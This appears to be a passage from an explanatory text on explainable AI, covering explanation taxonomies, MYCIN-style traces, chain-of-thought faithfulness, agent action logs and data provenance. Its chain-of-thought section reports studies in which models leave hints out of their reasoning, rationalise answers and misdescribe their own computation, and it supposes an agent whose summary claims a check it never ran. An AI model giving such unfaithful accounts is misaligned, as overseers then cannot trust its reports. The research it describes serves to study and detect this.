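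The source literature contains similar overlaps. *Foundations*, by Chari and colleagues, repeats the expert-system division between "why" and "how" explanations, but adds that trace-based explanations captured both. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) describes clinicians who needed contrastive explanations "to provide an intuition about which drug is the most recommended". This intuition is about the drugs more than the model, but the contrast is still meant to produce it.

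The five types are arguably a list of topics that researchers discuss rather than a taxonomy, because one explanation can belong to several types. If an experiment finds that contrastive explanations help users more than traces do, the contrastive texts may also have been traces, and may have helped because they were shorter. A company that advertises three types of explanation may be offering one text that fits all three.

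One reply is to treat the types as independent dimensions rather than exclusive categories, as Speith does with the properties of explainer methods. A designer would then check a text for each type separately. The table shows these checks for three statements about patient A.

| Statement | Steps | Origin | Reasons to accept | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1.60 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.54, which is at least 2.0" | yes | no | no | no |
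| "Patient A's BMI added 0.64, but patient B's added nothing" | yes | no | no | yes |
| "A certified laboratory measured the glucose, so the value is reliable" | no | yes | yes | no |

There is no column for intuition, because filling it in would require testing the physician's predictions. The other four types are therefore properties of an explanation, while intuition is something an explanation may or may not achieve. This seems to be the most serious flaw in the list, and treating the types as dimensions exposes it but does not fix it.

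### Explanatory pluralism

The other reply is that explanations need not fit a single scheme. Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, describes explanatory pluralism as the view that explanations are too varied for any unified account. Explanatory monism is the view that explanations are similar enough for one general account.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, applies pluralism to AI and argues that researchers should sort explanations by how to judge them. Yao starts from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, roughly that X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. On this view an explanation is useful because it identifies something that a person could change, and different types identify different things to change. Yao divides them along two axes, from particular to general and from mechanistic to social,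 which gives four types. The clinic supplies an example of each:

- A diagnostic explanation identifies the mechanism behind one output. Patient A's BMI added 0.64 to the score.
- An expectation explanation gives a stable regularity in the model's behaviour. Every weight in the formula is positive, so a higher glucose, BMI or age never lowers the score.
- An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, for example by telling patient A in everyday words which measurements were high.
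- A role explanation places the model in its social setting, for example by describing when a physician must review a flag.

Each type has its own standard of success. The diagnostic explanation fails if BMI did not add 0.64, even if it is clear, while the explication has to be something patient A can follow, so accuracy alone is not enough. Yao illustrates the difference with a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug. The doctor's qualifications help to show that they were entitled to prescribe, but not that the prescription was right.

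The types also depend on one another. An explication should match the mechanism that produced the output, so it needs an accurate diagnostic explanation. A role explanation may need both an explication and an expectation explanation, since a model that nobody understands or can predict is hard to trust with a job. Even so, Yao holds that no type can replace another. Similarly, a flight recorder may show what an aircraft did before a crash, but investigators also need to know about the pilots, the maintenance and the rules, and must recommend how to prevent another accident.

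Yao puts LIME and Shapley values, the quantities behind SHAP, among the diagnostic methods, and recommends calling such methods "AI Model Diagnostics" to avoid giving them too much authority. This is good advice, but classing LIME as diagnostic only describes its purpose and doesn't establish that it works. If LIME's surrogate fits the model badly near patient A, its weights will point to the wrong thing to change. The categories also overlap. Yao classes a tool that presents feature relevance in contrastive terms under explication, although the feature relevance itself is diagnostic.

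According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), the philosopher Jaegwon Kim would accept several explanations of one event only if someone can say how they are related. The paper adopts a looser pluralism without this condition, and concludes that no single answer from an automated system can be guaranteed to explain a decision to everyone. *Social Construction of XAI* similarly argues that groups with different interests mean different things by explainability, and that settling on one meaning too early could stifle innovation.

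*How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity* (2020) describes a dilemma for pluralists. If nothing unites all explanations, it is unclear why they all count as explanations, and if something does, pluralism looks like monism. The dilemma is less severe in AI than in the philosophy of science, because most definitions of explanation give the types the common purpose of helping someone understand a system. The types can share that purpose and still need different tests. A trace has to match the steps, a provenance account has to name the true source, and a justification has to offer good reasons. A contrastive explanation has to identify what made the difference between fact and foil, and an intuition has to let the reader predict what the model will do. The five types are therefore defensible as a list of standards but not as a taxonomy, since a text can belong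 to two types and must then pass both tests.

### Definitions that a program can check

The Explanation Ontology offers a more formal answer. An ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary of classes and the relations between them. Chari and colleagues designed it for people who build AI systems and need to know which explanations they can offer. They criticize earlier taxonomies for neglecting users, and one by Arrieta and colleagues for confusing types of explanation with forms of presentation. The first version had the nine types from *Directions*. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) describes an expanded version with fifteen.

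Each type has sufficiency conditions, a list of what must be present for an explanation to count as that type. Chari and colleagues write these conditions first as plain questions and then as logical restrictions. A reasoner, a program that draws inferences from the definitions, compares the restrictions with the description of an explanation and assigns every type that fits. An explanation can have more than one type, so overlap is not a problem.

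For a contrastive explanation, the plain conditions are these:

1. Is there a recommendation, A, that the system made, and what facts led to it?
2. Is there another recommendation, B, that did occur or could have occurred?
3. What was the foil that led to B?
4. Can A and B be compared?

The ontology uses "foil" for the information that would have led to the alternative, not for the alternative itself. To describe patient A's case, a designer would record the flag as one recommendation and link it to a BMI of 33, marked as a fact. The designer would record "no flag" as another recommendation and link it to a BMI of 25, marked as a foil, because that BMI would have lowered the score to 1.90. The designer would then add an explanation linked to both recommendations. The reasoner can then infer that the explanation is contrastive, even if nobody has labelled it that way.

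The logical restriction is looser than the questions. In the version Tetherless World prints, an explanation is contrastive if it depends on a recommendation that used a fact and on a recommendation that used a foil. The restriction has no equivalent of the fourth question, so an explanation could pair patient A's flag with an unrelated recommendation, such as one about the staff lunch, and still qualify. It also doesn't require two different recommendations, because one that used both a fact and a foil would meet both conditions.

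A reasoner also has to take the labels as given. In the 2020 paper's example, a clinician wants to know why a system recommends drug B over drug A. The example labels the guidelines' preference for drug B as the "fact" and the patient's high blood sugar, which makes drug A insufficient, as the "foil". By the written definition, the foil should be something that would have led to drug A, but high blood sugar rules drug A out. Either kind of information is sensible to give a clinician, and the reasoner would accept either as a foil because it checks only for the label.

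Chari tests the ontology on six use cases, which show what it does well. For a credit model, the reasoner finds explanations about the data for a data scientist, similar cases for a loan officer and a contrastive explanation for a customer. For a food recommender, it infers that the season is part of the environment, and so classes "cauliflower is in season" as a contextual explanation. In a health survey, however, it also classes an explanation of which questionnaire is most representative as contextual, because the patients took part in the questionnaires. Chari admits that this is "less obvious", and few readers would call it contextual. The evidence that the ontology helps its intended users is weak, because the review panel consisted of two system designers from Chari's own laboratory.

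Restrictions can establish that an explanation has the right parts, but even perfect ones cannot establish that the parts are true, that the system used them (faithfulness), or that anyone understands the explanation. For example, one condition for an everyday explanation is that an account of the world can be simplified to appeal to the user, and a reasoner cannot check this. Intuition, which is not among the fifteen types, would be hard to add for the same reason.

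The published restrictions also need checking. Tetherless World's catalogue gives the same restriction for six types (everyday, fairness, impact, rationale, responsibility, and safety and performance), and another shared restriction for counterfactual and data explanations. A reasoner that applied these restrictions could not tell the types in each group apart. This may well be a copying error on the page, because in Chari's use cases the reasoner finds data explanations without also classifying them as counterfactual.

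The plain condition for a trace-based explanation is a record of the steps by which the system reached its recommendation, and the clinic's arithmetic satisfies it. But the logical restriction admits only traces from decision trees and knowledge-based systems. As printed, it would exclude traces from a regression model that shows every step of its calculation, and from every neural network, including a language model that writes out its reasoning.

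## Reasoning traces

Reasoning traces, which set out the steps behind a result, come in two quite different kinds. An execution log is a record that software writes as it carries out each step. A self-report is a text in which a system describes its own steps. For patient A at the invented clinic, the trace looks like this:

1. Read the measurements: glucose 140, BMI 33, age 50.
2. Glucose: 0.04 × (140 − 100) = 1.60.
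3. BMI: 0.08 × (33 − 25) = 0.64.
4. Age: 0.03 × (50 − 40) = 0.30.
5. Total: 1.60 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.54.
6. Compare 2.54 with the threshold of 2.0. It is higher, so flag the patient.

If the clinic's program writes each line as it does the calculation, the list is an execution log. If the clinic instead gives the formula and the measurements to a language model, which produces the flag and the same six lines, the list is a self-report. The arithmetic is still correct, but the model may have produced the flag for another reason, such as a physician's guess in the file that patient A has diabetes. Because the lines are the same in both cases, a reader can't tell from them whether the list is a log or a self-report.

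### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

The traces of expert systems were execution logs. Darlington's *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* describes them as a history of the rules a program invoked during a consultation. The best-known such system, MYCIN, identified the bacteria that might be causing an infection and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, most with a certainty factor, a number indicating how strongly the conclusion follows when the conditions hold.

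MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about the organism's identity, and each unresolved condition in those rules became a new goal. When it needed a fact that the rules could not supply, it asked the physician. Every question was therefore part of a chain of goals and rules, and the physician could move along that chain with the WHY and HOW commands.

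Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN displays Rule 037. In plain words, the rule has four conditions:

- the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test);
- it is rod-shaped;
- it is facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen);
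- the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four hold, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. MYCIN displays the conditions it has already established separately from those still open. Here the first three are established, so the physician can see that the answer about the hospital will decide whether the rule applies.

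A second WHY moves one level up the chain: MYCIN is looking for the organism's category because Rule 003 uses the category to find the organism's identity. HOW moves down the chain, so if the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). The chain ends at facts the physician supplied, such as the stain. If the physician asks HOW about the stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

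Both commands relied on a history tree that MYCIN built as it ran. Each node held a goal and the question or rules MYCIN had tried for reaching it. The tree recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why, so MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached some conclusion. Rule 009, for example, takes a gram-negative stain and a round shape as strong evidence for *Neisseria*. For a rod-shaped organism, the tree would show that the rule had failed because of the shape.

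Such a trace is faithful by construction because the rules MYCIN printed were translations of the rules it ran, and the tree recorded events as they happened. The translation was largely automatic. MYCIN's developers built all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so a new rule needed no new explanatory text.

The guarantee did not extend to the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that selected and ran the rules. Scott and colleagues wrote their own knowledge of how the interpreter worked into the explanation routines by hand, rather than giving the routines a way to read its code. If a programmer had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations could therefore have stopped matching the program.

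### NEOMYCIN and the record of strategy

MYCIN's trace showed which rule had prompted a question, but not why MYCIN pursued its goals in the order it did. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes how much he found missing from MYCIN's rules when he tried to use them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. For example, one rule checks that the infection is meningitis before it checks that it is bacterial. A physician would recognize this as a sensible strategy of establishing the general disease before the specific one. MYCIN could not explain the strategy because it contained only the order of the conditions.

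The order of the rules was more misleading. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student who read the trace could easily look for a medical reason that didn't exist.

*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger) presented a new version of MYCIN that kept diagnostic strategy separate from medical knowledge. By 1983, according to *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels), the strategy consisted of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are rules for carrying out a task by starting other tasks or applying medical rules. None of the tasks or metarules referred to medicine.

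In NEOMYCIN, typing WHY moved the explanation up through the tasks, and typing HOW moved it down. Hasling and colleagues give the example of Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. When NEOMYCIN asks whether Mary has a fever and the user types WHY, it answers that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Later it asks whether she has been in hospital recently, and it answers WHY by saying that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into her medical history. This second question comes from a general policy rather than from considering a particular disease, and MYCIN could not explain such a policy.

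To produce these answers, NEOMYCIN kept what Hasling and colleagues call an audit trail. Whenever a task started or a metarule succeeded, the system recorded details such as the hypothesis under test, the metarule responsible, and the questions and answers that followed. The strategic explanations were therefore as faithful as MYCIN's rule traces, but only where the strategy was written in the metarules. Some of it was still in ordinary functions, and NEOMYCIN could not explain those actions properly until the developers rewrote two of the functions as tasks and metarules.

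NEOMYCIN still could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order or what justified them. Hasling and colleagues left both problems for later work. They also found in trials that people had to understand the medical concepts to appreciate an explanation of strategy.

### What a chain of thought records

An execution log of a neural network could also be made, listing every multiplication. It would be completely faithful, but nobody could read it, because a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it produces. A chain of thought is far shorter and in ordinary language, so it is tempting to treat it as the readable trace that the network otherwise lacks.

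A reasoning trace can help to produce the answer. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. Once the model has written an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model first writes that the third side is 13, then adds the three sides to get 30. Without the written 13, it would have to do both steps internally. In such a case the trace is part of the calculation, unlike a description written afterwards.

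A reasoning trace contains only the tokens that the model produced, not the computation that selected them. Many parts of the network work in parallel, while a written argument presents one sequence of steps. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out something like a root calculation, and match the question to similar ones from its training, all at the same time. If someone deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12", the model can still answer 12 in another way, so the answer does not depend on that step, even though the step is true.

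Sometimes the text is also wrong about the calculation. A model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 and a few lines later use 13, without mentioning a correction. The final answer is right, but following the written steps would give a different one. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a network influence one another and the output. According to Barez and colleagues, the model used some features that calculated the sum and others that worked like a lookup table, including one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

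This description came after the answer, so it is not direct evidence about a chain of thought that a model writes before answering. A closer case from the same research used a prompt with a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. The attribution graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

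### Tests with hints

Tracing a network's internals is slow, so most tests of chain of thought use hints. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Suppose a language model correctly scores patient B at 1.66 and does not flag the patient. The clinic then adds a note that a senior physician expects a flag, and the model flags patient B. A chain of thought that discusses only glucose leaves out the note, which was the deciding factor.

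Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The models often followed the pattern, and Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The pattern never appeared in the chains of thought, which instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

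In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed chain does not necessarily give a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

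*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download), using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest for those that appealed to consistency, at 35.5 per cent.

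These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints that gave a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent is too wide to be due to classification alone.

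Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate block, and many products show users only the answer that follows. Using a keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning blocks but only about 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The difference may simply be due to length, since an answer is much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it. In either case, someone who reads only the answer is unlikely to learn about the hint.

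A single percentage cannot describe how faithful a model is, because faithfulness can depend even more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. Its chain of thought acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it has to compress a lot of parallel computation into a few sentences. They tested three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the usual standard, which counts a chain as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. When they replaced these chains with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings,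 and 60 per cent changed in one. The chains had therefore influenced the answers even though they did not mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. If a chain omits the hint only because it is compressed, some of the other attempts should include it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90 per cent for one model, but below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option, extra attempts made little difference. By their measure, compression explains some omissions but not others.

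Their distinction is useful, but it is of limited help to the reader of a chain of thought, who usually sees one attempt and not 16. How much an omission matters also depends on what is missing. A trace for patient A that left out age would be incomplete, but glucose and BMI add up to 2.24, enough for the flag. A trace for patient B that left out the senior physician's note would contain nothing that could explain the flag.

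### Tests that change the text

Another way to test a chain of thought is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. The answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others. They used the paraphrases to test whether the exact wording held hidden information that helped the models answer, since paraphrasing would remove it. They concluded that any such information contributed little to the models' accuracy.

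Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to explain the variation between tasks. They took questions a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its chain of thought, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The change might turn a 2 into a 7, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option is correct. They then counted how often the false step led the model to a wrong answer. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, over 21,238 continuations.

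| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | False step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on the written steps. This comparison is not quite fair, because only the school mathematics questions had numerical changes, so Jia and Mu tried the missing combinations. They found that difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. False statements in words misled the model on 6.5 per cent of the continuations for school mathematics, while false numbers misled it on 64.5 per cent of those for harder arithmetic.

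The result held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, but was weaker for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from a reasoning model and followed false steps less often. All three models are small, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones. A model that recovers from a false step may also still have used the text. A language model classified about 27 per cent of Gemma's continuations as explicitly correcting the error, which Gemma could do only by using what was written. Two human annotators found this figure too high, though they agreed completely on which continuations had followed the false step.

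Even when a model needs its chain of thought, some of its computation may not be visible there. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 models with filler tokens, meaningless text such as a row of dots that gives a model more room to compute without writing any steps. On one of two tasks, filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 51.0 to 61.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent, although technical limits on prompting it may have distorted that figure.

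A chain of thought may also continue after the answer is settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a point in the chains of reasoning models after which further steps have little effect on the answer. These later steps can look like careful checking, but they are closer to commentary on a decision the model has already made.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful one. Each step must matter to the answer, so replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning, not on something else that the reasoning hides. The text must include all the critical causes, but it need not include every internal operation. Finally, the steps must be sound by the standards of the subject, such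 as logic or law.

The evidence from hints, silent corrections and the addition example shows that chains of thought often break these conditions. Since a reader usually cannot tell from the text when this has happened, Barez and colleagues conclude that the text alone is not enough. They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the method or a safety argument relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. This was the case in 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

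The soundness condition is doubtful, because a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain the bad steps. Barez and colleagues accept this and say soundness is not a strict requirement, but then describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. Their argument is stronger without soundness, because the other three conditions are already hard to meet.

The main reply is that a chain of thought is informative when a model could not do the task without it. On a hard problem, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is one of the causes of the answer. Jia and Mu's results support this, since false steps did the most damage on the hardest questions. Barez and colleagues partly accept this reply. They recommend judging faithfulness task by task and continuing to use chains of thought for communication and for monitoring models.

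However, a text can be necessary without being complete. A model may need its written steps for a long calculation and still follow a hint that it never mentions. It may also need the space the steps provide more than their content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on random or corrupted intermediate steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones. The reply therefore justifies only limited trust. When a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps, the steps probably contributed to the answer, and an error in them is a good place to look for the cause of a wrong answer. Checking whether they include everything that mattered requires changing the input or examining the network.

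Some people think this standard is too strict, since humans also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, while users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity in a way that would be unacceptable with a person. Both points are fair, though the second will be more persuasive when the inspection methods work well on the largest models.

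### Action logs of agents

Language-model agents have brought back the execution log. An agent calls tools to search a database, run a program or edit a file. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. That software can record the time, the tool, the exact request and the result. Like MYCIN's history tree, the log is faithful by construction, because the software that performs the action also writes the record.

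Suppose the clinic uses an agent to prepare patient A's file. The log might show that the agent requested the latest glucose value from the laboratory database, received 140, ran the formula and saved a flag. In its summary, the agent might add that it compared the value with an earlier test. If the log contains no request for an earlier test, the summary is wrong. The log is better evidence of what the agent did, and anyone can check the summary against it without knowing how the model works.

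The log does not show why the agent chose one action over another. That choice happened inside the network, and the only readable account of it is the chain of thought between the actions. The full record therefore alternates between log entries, which are faithful by construction, and chain of thought, which may not be faithful. The two often appear in the same window and typeface, so reviewers should distinguish between them.

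A log can also show where an error came in. Jia and Mu point out that agents increasingly work from steps they did not write, such as the output of a tool, a retrieved document or the reasoning of another agent. If the laboratory database returned 410 instead of 140, the agent might reason flawlessly and still reach a wrong result. The chain of thought would look fine, but the log would contain the false value and the request that produced it.

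Action logs have the same weakness that Hasling and colleagues found in NEOMYCIN, which could not explain what happened inside its ordinary functions. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the log may contain a single entry for the whole run, even if the script changed a thousand files. The software's developers have to decide in advance, before anything goes wrong, how much detail to record.

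### Debugging, audit and the limits of traces

Traces are most useful to people looking for faults, and MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on the project's history, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realized that physicians could use the same display if it were in English. Randall Davis later renamed the command WHY and added HOW and the history tree.

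A trace suits debugging because it divides a result into steps that someone can check separately. If the clinic's program had added 6.40 for BMI instead of 0.64, the error would be visible in the third line of patient A's trace. A trace also suits an audit because an auditor may need to establish whether a system followed its procedure in a particular case. Both tasks require an execution log. A chain of thought can help a developer or auditor decide where to look, but an auditor who treated it as proof of what happened would be relying on the system's own description.

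The most obvious limitation is length. Patient A's trace has six lines because the formula has three terms, but an agent that works for a day can produce more entries than anyone will read. To shorten the trace, someone has to decide which steps matter, and the trace doesn't indicate which ones do.

Many steps in a trace are also just bookkeeping. Clancey found that some conditions in MYCIN's rules were there only to avoid pointless questions. One rule checks that a blood count is available before it uses the number of white cells, and another checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism. A trace gives these conditions the same prominence as the medical evidence. NEOMYCIN had the same problem. When the user asked how it was trying to decide whether Mary had tuberculosis, it listed eight steps, and four of them were "thorough consideration to any recent findings".

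The most serious limitation of a trace is that it contains no reasons for the rules themselves. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. That reason was not in the program, so MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but not why the rule existed. Swartout later tried to fill this gap in a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The clinic's trace has the same gap. Its six lines show that the program multiplied patient A's excess glucose by 0.04, but not why the number is 0.04.

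## Provenance

Provenance covers where a system and its information came from, while a trace covers what the system did with that information. The invented clinic could print all six lines of patient A's arithmetic without knowing which laboratory measured the glucose. The formula also has a provenance. A statistician might have obtained its weight of 0.04 for glucose by fitting the formula to the records of 2,000 earlier patients.

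### A standard for source records

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has published a common model for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The relations between them have names in the past tense, because they describe what happened and not what should happen. A PROV chain for patient A's flag could look like this:

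| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose reading of 140 | wasGeneratedBy | Laboratory test |
| Laboratory test | used | Patient A's blood sample |
| Laboratory test | wasAssociatedWith | Technician |
| Technician | actedOnBehalfOf | Hospital laboratory |
| Model weights | wasGeneratedBy | Model fitting |
| Model fitting | used | Records of 2,000 earlier patients |
| Model fitting | wasAssociatedWith | Statistician |
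| Scoring run | used | Glucose reading, model weights |
| Flag | wasGeneratedBy | Scoring run |
| Flag | wasDerivedFrom | Glucose reading, model weights |

The chain leading to the flag has two branches, one starting from patient A's blood and the other from the records of 2,000 other people.

The last row adds information that the others don't, because an activity can use one entity and produce another without the first influencing the second. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the scoring run might open a file that also contains patient A's address, which has no effect on the flag. PROV does not specify how much influence counts as derivation, so whoever writes the record has to decide. That decision is easy for the clinic's formula, but it is the main difficulty with a neural network.

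If the statistician refits the formula next year, the new weights are a new entity, and the record still shows which version scored patient A. PROV can also describe the provenance of a provenance record, such as who wrote the chain above.

Nanopublications apply the same idea to single scientific claims. According to Chari and colleagues, they were designed to preserve the context that a claim loses when it is extracted from a paper. Each nanopublication has three parts. The assertion contains the claim, broken into simple statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. The provenance contains the evidence for the claim, such as a citation. The publication information gives the author and date of the nanopublication. Suppose a text-mining program extracts from a study the assertion that a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and publishes it as a nanopublication. If the assertion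 is wrong, the error may be in the study or in the extraction, and a reader can investigate both because the nanopublication lists the study and the program separately.

### Why-provenance and where-provenance

Databases allow a finer record, because a query combines particular rows in a known way. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) distinguished two kinds of provenance for a query result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether the result exists. Where-provenance is the location the query extracted a value from. Suppose the clinic has two tables, each with one row about patient A.

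| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Patients | Name A, BMI 33 |
| g1 | Readings | Name A, glucose 140 |

A physician asks for the name and BMI of every patient with a glucose reading above 130, and the database returns "A, 33". The why-provenance of this result is the pair {p1, g1}, the patient row and the glucose row, because patient A would not be in the result without both. The where-provenance of the 33 is only the BMI cell in p1, since the query copied nothing from g1.

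*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines a witness as a set of rows that is enough to produce a result. If the laboratory adds a second reading of 150 as row g2, the result has two witnesses, {p1, g1} and {p1, g2}, so deleting either reading alone would not remove the result. The paper also describes how-provenance, which shows how the rows combine. Here it is the expression p1·g1 + p1·g2, where multiplication joins rows that the query used together and addition separates the alternatives.

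The "why" in why-provenance refers to the data that were enough to produce the result, not to medical grounds. Provenance also depends on how the query is written. If the physician's query took the name from the Readings table instead of the Patients table, the result would look the same, but the where-provenance of the name would change from p1 to g1.

### Attribution to training data

Training a model, by contrast, combines the rows. The weight of 0.04 came from all 2,000 records, not from a single cell. A language model has billions of weights and may have been trained on trillions of words, so researchers have to estimate which parts of the training text an output depends on, a task they call training-data attribution.

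The ideal test would be to remove one training example, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can afford to do this for every example. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted a shortcut from statistics, the influence function, which estimates the effect without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it in this form, here in slightly simpler notation:

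I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output in question. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts a piece of data, and its gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes with each weight. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ estimates, up to scale, how the weights would move if z were removed, with smaller movements where the loss curves more sharply. Multiplying by ∇L(z′)ᵀ converts this movement into a change in the loss on z′. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives roughly how much that loss would rise if z had been absent, so a positive score means that z helped the model predict z′.

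A model with a single weight is enough to check the formula. Suppose the model predicts the same glucose value for everyone, and the statistician fits it to 100 readings that average 120, so it predicts 120. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the prediction minus the true value, and H is 1. One of the training readings was 150, and the statistician wants to know how much it helped with a new patient whose glucose is 140. The gradients are 120 − 150 = −30 and 120 − 140 = −20. Their product is 600, and dividing by the 100 readings gives a predicted rise in loss of 6 if the reading is removed. When the statistician removes it and refits the model, the prediction falls to about 119.7 and the loss rises from 200 to 206.11, an increase of 6.11, which is very close to the estimate.

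The estimate is close here because the loss is bowl-shaped and the model is exactly at its minimum. The influence function formula depends on both conditions, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate them. Their loss surfaces have flat or downward-curving directions, and developers rarely train them to a minimum. The standard fixes make the formula computable but change what it estimates. For a language model, H is also far too large to invert, so every practical method approximates it.

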